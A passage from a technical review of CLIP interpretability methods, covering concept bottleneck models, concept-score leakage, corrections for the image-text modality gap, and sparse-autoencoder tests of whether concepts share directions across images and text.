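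Centering also changes the effect of editing a score. When a model misclassified a picture of a strainer as "poke bonnet", Oikarinen and colleagues corrected the prediction by changing the score of "a hat" from 2.70 to 0, which is the average on their scale. If the raw scores of "a hat" had an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.02, setting a raw score to zero would put it ten standard deviations below average. No real image would have such a score, and the edit could change the prediction for that reason alone.

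*CHOQOLATE* (2026) rescales each concept's CLIP scores so that the lowest in the training set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This removes the offset too, since adding a constant to every score moves the lowest and highest by the same amount. But for every concept, at least one training image scores 1, even if none of the images show it. Dividing by the standard deviation causes a similar problem, because it makes small, meaningless variations look as large as real ones. Both methods show how an image compares with the others but can't establish that a concept is present.

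### Testing whether scores detect concepts

Kazmierczak and colleagues tested presence directly on ImageNet (everyday objects and their parts), MonumAI (908 pictures of monuments with architectural features), and CUB (birds). Each case used two classes and a concept that belongs to only one of them. In one ImageNet case, they compared the "tail" scores of tiger cats with a visible tail, tiger cats without one, and gondolas.

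They sampled images of the same class with and without the concept and averaged each group's scores. They counted a failure when the average was higher for the images without the concept. Scores unrelated to the concept would fail about half the time.

| Dataset | Same class, concept present | Same class, concept absent | Other class, concept absent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
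| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The per-concept offset cannot explain these failures, because each comparison ranks images for a single concept and the offset adds the same amount to every image's score. Subtracting the image mean would therefore fix none of them.

The class of an image affects its concept scores far more than the presence of the concept does. Changing the class lowered the average score by 1.4 to 4.4 points, while removing the concept changed it by less than 0.2. Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that CLIP relies on associations with the class, so a cat raises the score for "tail" whether or not its tail is in the picture. This is plausible given CLIP's training, because a caption that mentions a cat seldom specifies which parts of it are visible. Distinguishing cats with visible tails from cats without them therefore does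 little to help CLIP match images with captions. If Schrodi and colleagues are right that such incomplete captions also cause the modality gap, then the gap and CLIP's reliance on associations have a common cause, even though the constant part of the gap does not produce the failures.

Weaknesses in the test could also raise the failure rate. Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that images without the concept include more close-ups, which may score higher for other reasons. The test also uses uncentered text embeddings, so the text mean can contribute to the failures. Each dataset has only nine or ten combinations of classes and concept, so the difference between 40% and 50% may not mean much.

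The CUB result is the least certain because an automatic detector, Grounding DINO, labeled where each concept appears. One case compares whip-poor-wills with and without a "brown or grayish body". A recognizable picture of this bird nearly always shows its body, so the detector probably missed it in many of the "absent" images.

To reduce the influence of context, Kazmierczak and colleagues split each concept score into contributions from attention heads and image patches, as Gandelsman and colleagues do. They then gave more weight to heads whose heatmaps overlapped with the outlines of concepts in labelled images. They measured the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image of the same class without it, where 0.5 is chance. This probability rose from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet, from 0.550 to 0.587 on MonumAI and from 0.485 to 0.533 on CUB. The improved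 scores still detect concepts poorly, but a bottleneck can classify well with such scores, since classifiers built on them lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on every dataset.

### Zero-shot concept bottlenecks

Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, remove the trained classifier altogether. Their method starts from about five million noun phrases taken from captions and works in three steps:

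1. Find the 2,048 phrases whose embeddings have the highest cosine with the image embedding.
2. Use a lasso to rebuild the image embedding as a weighted sum of those phrases, with positive or negative weights.
3. Choose the class whose text embedding is most similar to the rebuilt embedding.

This method is close to SpLiCE, but without centering. The first step ranks phrases by raw score, so the offsets affect which phrases are available to the second step. The second step then has to reconstruct the image mean as well as what is specific to the image. Unlike SpLiCE, the method also allows negative weights. In the explanation of a photograph of a West Highland white terrier, the largest weight was a negative one on "maltese dog terrier".

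The method was slightly more accurate than ordinary zero-shot classification, averaging 54.28% over 12 datasets compared with 53.73%. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that it reduces the modality gap between the image and the class names. To check this, they measured the distance between the image embeddings and the class-name embeddings, which was 1.74 × 10⁻³ for the original image embeddings and 0.86 × 10⁻³ for the rebuilt ones.

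Both numbers are far smaller than the 0.82 that Liang and colleagues found for CLIP's mean offset, so they are probably on a different scale. If they are squared differences averaged over the model's 512 coordinates, the distances would be about 0.94 and 0.66. Some reduction is expected in any case, because the rebuilt embedding is a sum of text embeddings, which tends to move it towards the text region even if the chosen phrases describe the image badly.

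The smaller gap is also a doubtful explanation for the gain in accuracy. With phrases from only one small caption collection, Flickr30K, the method still rebuilt images from text, but average accuracy fell to 52.62%. On ImageNet, the method also lowered accuracy for two of the strongest models, from 79.03% to 78.27% and from 83.85% to 83.40%. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) tested whether a smaller gap improves accuracy by moving CLIP's image and text means together in steps. The gap shrank at every step, but zero-shot accuracy eventually fell. The choice of phrases may matter more. A collection of five million is likely to contain phrases closely related to many class names, and a large weight on such a phrase would directly favor the related class.

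Yamaguchi and colleagues compared explanation quality by using SigLIP to score each method's top ten concepts against the image. Their method's concepts averaged 0.631, and those of label-free models averaged 0.549. However, the two methods choose different phrases, and some phrases score higher with every image, which is the problem centering is meant to solve. Selecting phrases by raw CLIP score favors these phrases, and SigLIP may also give many of them higher scores. Human labels give a better test. On bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes, concept accuracy was 60.5% for the zero-shot method and 71.6% for a bottleneck trained on the labels.

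### Accurate predictions from meaningless concepts

A concept score can help a classifier even if it doesn't measure its named concept. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept vectors with random ones in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random vectors, and bottlenecks with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than random ones of the same size.

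Linear algebra explains this result. If a model's embeddings vary in only m dimensions, then m or more random scores are enough to solve for the original embedding. A linear classifier can then combine the scores to make the same predictions as it would from the embedding, regardless of what the scores are named.

To measure the concepts separately, Schmalwasser and colleagues used synthetic pictures of objects with a known shape, color and texture, such as a red striped square. They trained a label-free bottleneck on CLIP's scores and fed its outputs to two classifiers. One learned its own weights, while the other applied the correct rule for deriving classes from concepts, so it could succeed only if each score measured the concept it was named after.

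| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Learned classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP scores | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Grounding DINO (a different bottleneck design) | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The learned classifier's accuracy was almost perfect in every case, so it did not reveal the errors. The first row also shows that a quarter of the labels can be wrong without much harm, provided the errors are random. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that the harm depends on whether the errors are correlated with the image model's activations. Random errors average out during training, but if CLIP gives "boat" a high score whenever an image contains water, the bottleneck learns to detect water.

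A constant offset cannot have harmed the training on CLIP scores, because the label-free loss is unaffected by constants. The errors must vary from image to image, like those in the concept-presence test. Geometric shapes on a white background are also unlike most of the images in CLIP's training data, so its scores may be better on photographs.

### Leakage

Researchers use the term leakage for information in a concept score that does not belong to the concept. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that predictions can be accurate while the scores fail to represent their assigned meanings. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure two kinds of leakage in models that classify an image together with a text. Task leakage is extra information about the class:

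leakage_j = max(0, [I(ĉ_j; y) − I(c_j; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉ_j is the model's score for concept j, c_j is the reference label, and y is the class. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the class. If the label removes 10% of that uncertainty and the model's score removes 40%, the leakage is 0.30. Inter-concept leakage applies the same idea to pairs of concepts. Adding a constant to a concept's scores changes neither kind of leakage, so centering the scores to remove the per-concept offset does not reduce leakage.

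Moreau and colleagues give an example from news articles about sports, music, food and technology. Early in training, the score for "athletic performance" was highest for sports, as it should be, but it also separated food articles from music and technology articles. A classifier could use these differences to recognize food, and the explanation would then include athletic performance.

Their own model, f-CBM, adds a penalty for task leakage to the training loss. It also replaces the final linear layer with a learned curve for each combination of concept and class, so that the concept scores do not have to make up for a classifier that is too simple. The results on the news articles were:

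| Model | Accuracy | Concept error | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 98.5% | – | – | – |
| Concepts and classifier trained separately | 97.3% | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Label-free, adapted to images and text | 98.1% | 1.806 | 0.388 | 0.130 |
| f-CBM | 97.7% | 0.079 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The label-free result is probably better than it looks. Concept error is the typical difference between the model's score and the label, but the label-free loss doesn't depend on the average or scale of the scores. The scores could correlate perfectly with the labels and still have a large error, so correlation would be a fairer measure. Moreau and colleagues also trained the concept layer and the classifier together, which lets class information leak into the concept scores. Oikarinen and colleagues fix the concept layer before they train the classifier, so their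 original version may leak less.

Moreau and colleagues then replaced the models' concept scores with the reference labels, one concept after another. If a classifier relies on the concepts, correct values should improve its predictions. Accuracy rose steadily for f-CBM and hardly changed for the label-free model. It fell for a third model, CT-CBM, which suggests that its classifier had been using the leaked information that the replacement removed.

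These results depend on the reference labels. For the news photographs, these were scores from a larger CLIP model, added to similar scores for the text. If CLIP gives every cat a high score for "tail", even when the tail is out of view, the reference labels include the same error, and a model that copies them has no leakage by this measure. Detecting such errors requires labels from people who have checked whether the tail is in the picture.

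## What subtracting the means leaves uncorrected

SpLiCE's centering step moves all the images by one vector and all the texts by another, so the two groups get the same average but keep their own shapes. Bhalla and colleagues call this step "modality alignment", but it doesn't necessarily put a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" in the same place. Other corrections for the gap remove less of the two means or delete content along with them.

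### Four corrections

Let m be the midpoint between the two means, (μI + μT)/2. The corrections in use are:

| Correction | Image embedding | Text embedding | Left of the two means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centering each modality | v − μI | t − μT | Nothing |
| Midpoint shift | v − μI + m | t − μT + m | m, in every embedding |
| Text mean only | v | t − μT | The image mean |
| Deleting coordinates | v with a few coordinates set to zero | t with the same coordinates set to zero | Everything in the other coordinates |

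The midpoint shift leaves a bias towards texts close to m. Dhimoïla and colleagues measured its effect on web images and captions, using embeddings that a sparse autoencoder had reconstructed. With CLIP, the correct match ranked first 88.2% of the time before any correction, 89.8% after centering and 70.4% after the midpoint shift. As a control, they added a random vector of length 1 instead of m, and the rate was 74.5%. The random vector lowered the rate less even though it is longer than m, probably because embeddings differ from one another more along m than along a random direction.

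*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) subtracts only the text mean, estimated from a large and varied set of words. Its method measures how much an image model relies on a concept such as "smiling". It finds the 50 images that score highest for the concept, hides the part of each image that shows it, and records how much the model's output changes. Subtracting the text mean is enough here because the method ranks images for one concept at a time, but it would not be enough for ranking words. The method chooses how to hide the concept by using the difference between two image embeddings, which cancels the image mean.

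Tokas and colleagues tested the correction against reference scores, which they got by hiding regions already marked as showing each concept. Across four encoders and two datasets, subtracting the text mean raised the correlation with these scores in seven of eight cases. On face photographs, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.35 with OpenCLIP but fell from 0.41 to 0.37 with CLIP. When they also made the concept directions orthogonal to one another, the correction helped in four cases and hurt in four. Orthogonalization already shrinks the component that all the concept directions share, which probably leaves little for subtracting the text mean to correct.

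Schrodi and colleagues delete the few coordinates in which the two means differ most. When Dhimoïla and colleagues tried this on CLIP, the length of the mean offset fell from 0.72 to 0.22, so the deleted coordinates held about 91% of its squared length. A linear classifier could still separate images from texts perfectly using the remaining coordinates. Unlike centering, deleting a coordinate also removes whatever it encodes about individual images, which may be why the deletion makes CLIP worse at matching images with text.

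### How the choice of correction changes results

Sharma and Saxena compared four operations on CLIP and SigLIP embeddings. Three of them act only along the direction in which the pooled embeddings vary most, which nearly coincides with the mean offset. The first subtracts each modality's average position along that direction. The second, projection, removes each embedding's own position along it. The third is projection followed by rescaling to length 1. The fourth is full centering with rescaling. The table shows the average change in zero-shot accuracy, in recall when searching one modality with the other, and in search quality when images and texts are ranked together in one list. Recall and search quality run from 0 to 1.

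| Operation | Accuracy (points) | Recall | Mixed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract average position | −2.06 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Project | −2.13 | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Project and rescale | −9.14 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Center fully and rescale | +2.47 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

All four corrections helped when images and texts were ranked together, as expected if the gap had been sorting results by modality. Their effects on classification accuracy ranged from a 9-point loss to a 2-point gain. Full centering also removes the part of the image mean that lies outside the main direction, and it rescales the centered vectors. Either step could explain why full centering raised accuracy while subtracting the average position lowered it.

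For someone reading explanations, the number of changed answers matters more than the average accuracy. Subtracting the average position from the image embeddings changed the top-scoring class for 27% of images. About 8% went from right to wrong, 6% from wrong to right, and 13% from one wrong class to another. The top word in an explanation may be at least as sensitive, since many words in a vocabulary of thousands have nearly equal scores.

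Centering worked less well in other studies. Liu and colleagues found that it lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 62.6% to 60.2%. In *TowerBridge*, Alomari, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) tried centering each modality, applying a midpoint shift and subtracting a common mean, and none of these improved retrieval on MSCOCO for any CLIP model tested. They also looked for directions along which images agree more with plausible but wrong captions than with the right ones. The two strongest lined up with the gap and with the mean that images and texts share. Shrinking these two directions by 10% improved retrieval in every model, but deleting them made it worse in every model, so they carry useful content as well as bias.

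*When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* found that shrinking the gap too far can concentrate CLIP's predictions on a few classes. None of these results directly shows whether a correction makes word explanations more faithful, because the tasks test whether the class or caption is right, not whether the words accurately describe the embedding.

### Average similarities after centering

Bhalla and colleagues centered and renormalized MSCOCO embeddings, then found that the average cosine similarity was about zero between two images, between two captions, and between an image and a caption. They concluded from this that the modalities were aligned.

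Centering makes these averages zero almost regardless of where matching images and captions lie, because the averages depend only on the two means. Suppose two images are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and their captions are at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The average similarity between an image and a caption is zero, as in the MSCOCO test, yet each image is at right angles to its own caption.

A better check compares matching pairs with random ones. In Liu and colleagues' matching pairs, centering raised the average cosine only from 0.27 to 0.32. Random pairs average about zero after centering, so 0.32 is good evidence that the two encoders represent much of the same content in similar directions. But it corresponds to an angle of about 72 degrees, so the embeddings of a photograph and its caption are still far apart.

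Part of that angle comes from captions leaving out much of what their images show, not from the encoders. MSCOCO has several captions for each photograph, so the average centered cosine between two captions of the same photograph would help show how large that part is. If that cosine were also well below 1, differences in content would explain some of the 72 degrees.

### What the image mean contains

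Centering may also remove too much, since the image mean can include content that the reference images share. To check, Bhalla and colleagues decomposed their MSCOCO image mean into words. The words were "closeup", "flickr" and "posed" with uncentered word embeddings, and "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post" with centered ones. They conclude that centering removes information about the modality but nothing that distinguishes one image from another.

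Neither list names an everyday object, which is somewhat reassuring because MSCOCO is full of them. But some of the words do distinguish images. Only some photographs are close-ups, for example, and Bhalla and colleagues themselves count "macro shot" as a correct description of one MSCOCO picture. "Posed" may reflect the many people in the dataset. "Flickr" may describe MSCOCO better than it describes images in general, because the dataset's photographs came from that website.

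The check is also partly circular, because it uses SpLiCE to test a step that SpLiCE depends on. Subtracting the image mean from itself would leave nothing to decompose, so the check has to use an uncentered image vector, which centering was meant to avoid. Without centering, the fit tends to pick the words closest to the average image. The lists are therefore useful evidence of which words the bias favors, but much weaker evidence of what else is in the mean.

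The lists would omit content that is only weakly present in the image mean. Bhalla and colleagues usually set SpLiCE's penalty λ between 0.2 and 0.3, so a word with a cosine of 0.15 to the image mean would probably be missing. With an image mean of length 0.55, centering would still lower that word's score by about 0.08, a large difference at CLIP's temperature.

Labelled images can be used to check, without text, how much dog content centering removes from every image. That content is the difference between the average embedding of reference images with a dog and the average embedding of those without one, multiplied by the share of reference images that show dogs.

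### Choosing the reference images

Suppose someone wants to explain a photograph of a yellow bird against a blurred background. In a simplified model, an embedding contains 0.50 of "bird" if there is a bird in the picture, 0.30 of "yellow" if something is yellow, and 0.20 of "blurred background" if the background is blurred. One possible reference set contains only bird photographs, of which 20% show something yellow and 90% have a blurred background. The other is a general collection in which 2% of the pictures show a bird, 10% show something yellow and 5% have a blurred background. Centering then leaves:

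| Concept | Before centering | Bird photographs as reference | General collection as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bird" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.49 |
| "yellow" | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| "blurred background" | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

If we subtract the mean embedding of bird images, the explanation of the picture includes "yellow" but not "bird". This helps tell species apart but is misleading as a description of the photograph. If we subtract the mean of a general set of images instead, "bird" comes first, but "blurred background" also appears in the explanation of nearly every bird photograph. Neither explanation is wrong as long as the reader knows which images were averaged.

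SpLiCE subtracts the MSCOCO mean for all its datasets, including the tiny images of CIFAR100 and the portraits of CelebA. If a dataset's images share a feature that MSCOCO's lack, that feature stays in every embedding. In CIFAR100, this could include low resolution, which may then reduce the weight of words about the subject. No published experiment seems to have measured which words in an explanation change when the mean comes from a different dataset.

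There are measurements of how well a mean transfers. Dhimoïla and colleagues estimated the image and text means on LAION, then used them to center embeddings from LAION, MSCOCO and ImageNet. The table shows the length of the mean offset before and after:

| Model | LAION | MSCOCO | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.72 → 0.01 | 0.81 → 0.35 | 0.86 → 0.34 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.52 → 0.01 | 0.71 → 0.47 | 0.77 → 0.44 |
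| SigLIP | 0.97 → 0.01 | 1.04 → 0.38 | 1.13 → 0.37 |

Subtracting the LAION means removed almost all of the offset between the image and text means on LAION, but left between a third and two thirds of it on the other datasets. The two means must therefore have moved differently between LAION and those datasets. A change of subject matter alone need not cause this, because if it moved both means by the same vector, the offset would stay the same and the LAION means would still remove it.

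Differences in the text could be one reason the mean offset varies between datasets. People wrote MSCOCO's captions to describe the pictures, while LAION's texts come from web pages. For ImageNet, each text embedding was an average of about 80 captions for one class. A model therefore has no single mean offset that one can measure and reuse for every dataset.

Centering with the LAION means raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by 2 percentage points on average, even though much of the offset remained. The remaining offset therefore could not be seen from the accuracy results.

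### Evidence of residual mismatch

Even when the means come from the right dataset, images and texts remain easy to tell apart. Dhimoïla and colleagues measured the distance from every image and every caption to its tenth-nearest image. They then looked for the distance that best separated captions from images. If the two groups had the same distribution, this rule would be right about half the time. On CLIP embeddings the results were:

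| Correction | Length of mean offset | Accuracy of a linear classifier | Accuracy of the distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Centering each modality | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Deleting the offset direction | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Deleting a few coordinates | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

After centering, the two most common measures of the gap no longer detect it. The offset is zero, and a linear classifier does no better than chance. But 99% of the items can still be classified correctly by distance alone. In a larger CLIP model, the histograms of these distances remained separate after both centering and the midpoint shift.

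Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by splitting the gap into two parts. The centroid gap is the length of the mean offset, and the distribution gap is 1 minus the average cosine between images and their own captions after centering. Centering reduced the centroid gap from 0.686 to 0.020 and left the distribution gap at 0.685. The distribution gap could not have changed, because its definition already includes centering, though they present this as a finding. Only its size is informative, and that is equivalent to the average cosine of 0.32.

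A captioning experiment gives better evidence that the remaining mismatch matters. A small language model was trained to turn text embeddings back into text, and was then given image embeddings. If the two kinds of embedding were interchangeable, the model should caption the images well. Centering raised the CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human captions, only from 0.210 to 0.227, and left another measure, ROUGE-L, at 0.250. Fine-tuning CLIP to reduce both parts of the gap lowered the distribution gap to 0.392 and raised CIDEr to 0.356.

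Across different strengths of this fine-tuning, the distribution gap predicted the CIDEr score almost perfectly (R² = 0.986). But these were all versions of one method, and the relationship did not hold for every other method. AlignCLIP's distribution gap was 0.550, smaller than the original CLIP's, but its CIDEr score was only 0.112. Fine-tuning also changes the embeddings, so it doesn't help someone who wants to explain an existing model. At the strongest setting, it lowered ImageNet accuracy from 62.6% to 52.6%.

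Centering can be enough if the mean offset was the main obstacle, even if matching pairs are still far apart. *TextME* (2026) describes centered text embeddings and centered embeddings of other kinds of data as "functionally equivalent", so it trains on text alone and applies the result to other data. The captioning experiment suggests that centering is not enough for every task.

*Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) reports that the distance between an image and its caption hardly varies from pair to pair, and therefore treats the gap as a constant vector. But equal distances do not imply equal vectors, because two differences of the same length can point in different directions. The distances will also vary little whenever the cosines of matching pairs vary little. If those cosines averaged 0.30 and typically varied by 0.03, the variance of the distances would be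 only about 0.0006. Zhang and colleagues measured the differences directly and found that a constant vector accounted for only about half of their squared length, which is better evidence of how constant the gap is.

How the remaining mismatch affects explanations depends on whether it is random. *COMET* (2026), which studies models of audio and text, describes an earlier proposal that the difference between an image's embedding and its caption's embedding is a constant offset plus Gaussian noise. If so, errors in word scores would mostly cancel when averaged over many images, and a description of a whole dataset could be reliable even if explanations of single images were not. Systematic differences would instead keep favoring the same wrong words.

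The distance rule alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, because random noise in the captions would also move them away from the images. But removing one direction should hardly change noise spread evenly over hundreds of dimensions, and deleting the offset direction lowered the rule's accuracy from 0.99 to 0.89. The deletion is not exactly comparable to centering, because it leaves in place the part of the mean that images and texts share, which can affect the distances. Removing the directions that a sparse autoencoder found in only one modality lowered the accuracy further, to 0.63. This suggests much of the mismatch is systematic, and *COMET* also finds a structured gap between audio and text.

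## Whether a concept has the same direction in images and in text

Using the word "dog" to explain an image embedding assumes that CLIP encodes dogs along the same direction in images and text. Centering can't align the two directions, because it shifts embeddings without rotating concept directions. If the directions differ, a concept score captures only part of the image's dog content and mixes it with whatever else lies along the text direction. At a cosine of 0.9 between the directions, the score keeps 90% of the dog content, and the part of the text direction perpendicular to the image direction has length 0.44. At a cosine of 0.5, the score keeps half the dog content, and the perpendicular part has length 0.87.

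Comparing whole image and caption embeddings cannot show whether a concept has the same direction in both, because captions leave out much of what their images show. A proper test compares single concepts, using an image direction for a concept such as "dog" derived from images, not from the word.

### How sparse autoencoders test the assumption

A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from the embeddings alone. For an embedding x, it computes

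z = Π(Wx + b)

x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

Π keeps a few of the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrix W, the vector b and the vectors dⱼ, called atoms, to bring the rebuilt embedding x̂ as close as possible to x. Some versions also add a learned constant vector, the output bias, to x̂. An atom fires for an input when its zⱼ is not zero, and researchers work out what it stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

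Suppose one autoencoder is trained on embeddings of both images and captions. If the concept "dog" has the same direction in both, a single atom can represent it. If the directions differ, two atoms reconstruct the embeddings more accurately than one. Counting the atoms that activate for both images and captions therefore seems like a simple test of whether concepts have the same direction in both.

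### Atoms that fire for only one modality

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained autoencoders on 600,000 MSCOCO embeddings from each of four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, which learns by predicting images and text piece by piece. They gave each atom a modality score, which is its average activation on images divided by the sum of its average activations on images and text. An atom scores 1 if it fires only for images, 0 if it fires only for text, and 0.5 if it fires equally for both.

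In all four models, the scores were concentrated at 0 and 1. Some atoms scored about 0.5, but when Papadimitriou and colleagues weighted each atom by how strongly it activated overall, almost all of the weight fell on atoms specific to a single modality.

They then tested whether an embedding's position along each atom's direction predicts whether it is an image or a text, as it should if the atom points along the difference between the two. It did for many atoms, especially the most active ones. But for a substantial number, particularly in CLIP and AIMv2, the prediction was little better than guessing, so their directions were nearly orthogonal to the modality gap even though they fired for only one modality.

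The two findings are compatible because firing depends on a cut-off. Suppose photographs of dogs have a component of 0.40 along the dog direction, captions about dogs have 0.30, and the few atoms that Π keeps are those with at least about 0.35. The dog atom then fires only for photographs, although the direction is the same in both modalities. Other atoms must reconstruct the captions' dog content, and one of them may become a text-only dog atom that points almost the same way. The dog direction is also useless for telling images from captions, because most inputs have nothing to do with dogs and lie near zero on it.

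An atom that fires for only one modality is therefore weak evidence that a concept has different directions in images and text. Orthogonality to the modality gap is also weak evidence that the directions are the same. For example, if the gap runs along one axis, an image atom for dogs could lie along a second axis and a text atom for dogs along a third. Both atoms would then be orthogonal to the gap and to each other.

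Papadimitriou and colleagues calculated a bridge score for every pair of one image atom and one text atom. The score multiplies how strongly the two atoms activate together on matching images and captions by the cosine between their directions. An image atom for surfboards, for example, had high scores with several text atoms for related descriptions. Because x̂ is only a sum of atoms in their design, the scores for all pairs add up to the average dot product between a reconstructed image embedding and its reconstructed caption embedding. Each score therefore measures how much one pair contributes to the similarity that CLIP's training produced.

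### Penalties that favor shared atoms

Dhimoïla and colleagues argue that the split between image atoms and text atoms results largely from how autoencoders learn. Reconstruction error alone isn't enough to choose between dictionaries, so they add a preference for shared atoms. Their "Iso-Energy" assumption is that a concept shared by images and text has the same energy (the average squared activation of its atom) in both.

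The penalty is stricter than the equal-energy assumption. It favors a high cosine similarity between the activations z of an image and those of its caption, which pushes the same atoms to fire for both. An atom that fired for dogs in photographs and for cats in sentences could still have the same energy in both modalities.

They tested the penalty on artificial embeddings built from known directions, with similarities like those in CLIP. In one version, the shared concepts had almost identical directions in the two modalities (a cosine of 0.999). In the other, the cosine was only slightly higher than between a typical image and its caption. The table shows how far the learned atoms were from the true ones (lower is better) and how well their activations matched the true ones (higher is better).

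| True directions | Autoencoder | Distance from true atoms | Match with true activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Ordinary | 0.197 | 0.83 |
| Different | With penalty | 0.185 | 0.81 |
| Almost identical | Ordinary | 0.396 | 0.29 |
| Almost identical | With penalty | 0.184 | 0.52 |

The ordinary autoencoder rebuilt the embeddings almost perfectly but split shared concepts into separate image and text atoms. The penalty largely corrected this without creating shared atoms for concepts whose image and text directions were far apart. The test did not include intermediate cases, such as a cosine of 0.6 between the two directions, where it is hardest to say whether one atom or two would be right.

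Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, use a different penalty. For an image with activations z and a caption with activations w, they add

λ Σⱼ √(zⱼ² + wⱼ²)

If an image and its caption activate different atoms, each at strength 1, the penalty sums to 2. If both activate the same atom at strength 1, it is √2, or about 1.41, so sharing an atom lowers the penalty. During training, a random subset of atoms is also hidden, the same subset for an image and its caption, so that both must be represented with the remaining atoms.

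One test classifies images by comparing each image's activations with those of the class phrases. An autoencoder that splits every concept into separate image and text atoms would do no better than chance, since an image and a phrase would share no active atoms.

| Representation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 65.7% | 41.8% | 30.3% |
| With group-sparse penalty | 80.8% | 52.6% | 35.4% |
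| With penalty and hidden atoms | 84.2% | 55.4% | 37.3% |
| Original CLIP embeddings | 91.6% | 68.7% | 68.6% |

The gains show that an autoencoder can share many more atoms than it does by default. On ImageNet, most of the loss remains, so the shared atoms may be too coarse to separate similar classes.

Kaushik and colleagues also prove that whenever a fully split dictionary exists, a better-aligned dictionary with some shared atoms exists too. The theorem does not show that a compact set of shared concepts exists, because the new dictionary has one extra atom for every image-caption pair. Their training collection has roughly three million pairs, so this would add roughly three million atoms to a dictionary of 8,192.

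### What removing single-modality atoms does

To find out which atoms carry the similarity between images and captions, Dhimoïla and colleagues divided the total bridge score into two parts. One part comes from pairs in which at least one atom is shared, and the other from pairs in which neither is. They report the ratio of the two, from which the second part's share follows:

| Model | Ordinary autoencoder | With penalty |
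|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75% | 19% |
| CLIP, large | 39% | 20% |
| OpenCLIP | 20% | 6% |
| OpenCLIP, large | 10% | 6% |
| SigLIP | 42% | 31% |
| SigLIP 2 | 58% | 40% |

Shared atoms account for nearly all of the alignment between images and text in OpenCLIP, but in SigLIP 2, pairs of single-modality atoms still account for about 40% of it. The researchers' conclusion that shared atoms account for all of the alignment therefore doesn't hold for SigLIP 2.

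The split that the penalty repairs is partly specific to matching pursuit, the algorithm used for these results. Matching pursuit picks the atom that best fits the embedding, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder, here 20 times. An ordinary top-K autoencoder, which picks all its atoms at once, already had a share of about 34% on CLIP without any penalty, compared with 75% for matching pursuit.

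The other half of their claim is that single-modality atoms account for the modality gap. A few of these atoms had very high energy and were nearly identical. In one autoencoder, the high-energy text-only atoms had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.96. They never fired on the same input, and between them they fired for 46% of all inputs. Since half of the inputs were texts, nearly every text used exactly one of these atoms. The atoms are slight variations of a single constant vector, which suggests that the autoencoder had no better way to represent the text mean.

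Deleting all the single-modality atoms removes more than just the two means, and it brought the distance-based test closer to chance than any other correction did. It also transferred well from LAION to MSCOCO. Deleting the LAION atoms reduced CLIP's mean offset on MSCOCO to 0.15, less than half the offset that remained after subtracting the LAION means.

The deletion also removes information that helps retrieval. On LAION, only the smallest CLIP model lost much retrieval accuracy, but on MSCOCO every model did. The table shows how often the right match ranked first among 256 candidates, using rebuilt embeddings in every case.

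| Model | All atoms | Single-modality atoms removed | Centered instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53.4% | 43.0% | 55.1% |
| CLIP, large | 56.6% | 53.6% | 58.5% |
| OpenCLIP | 61.7% | 57.5% | 61.2% |
| OpenCLIP, large | 67.8% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| SigLIP | 63.6% | 58.1% | 65.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 63.6% | 60.0% | 62.8% |

The deletion lowered the rate by 3 to 10 points in every model, so the claim that it does no harm is false here. At least some of the single-modality atoms must contain information that helps match a picture with its caption. An atom may also be single-modality on LAION's web text but useful for MSCOCO's descriptive sentences. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet instead rose by 0.7 points on average, though centering raised it more.

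### Separate autoencoders for images and text

An autoencoder trained on both modalities may merge a concept's image and text directions or keep them separate, and this affects the directions one hopes to measure. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, avoid the problem by training one autoencoder on images and another on captions. To find corresponding atoms, they run both autoencoders on matching image-caption pairs and correlate each image atom's activations with each text atom's. They then measure the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between corresponding atoms.

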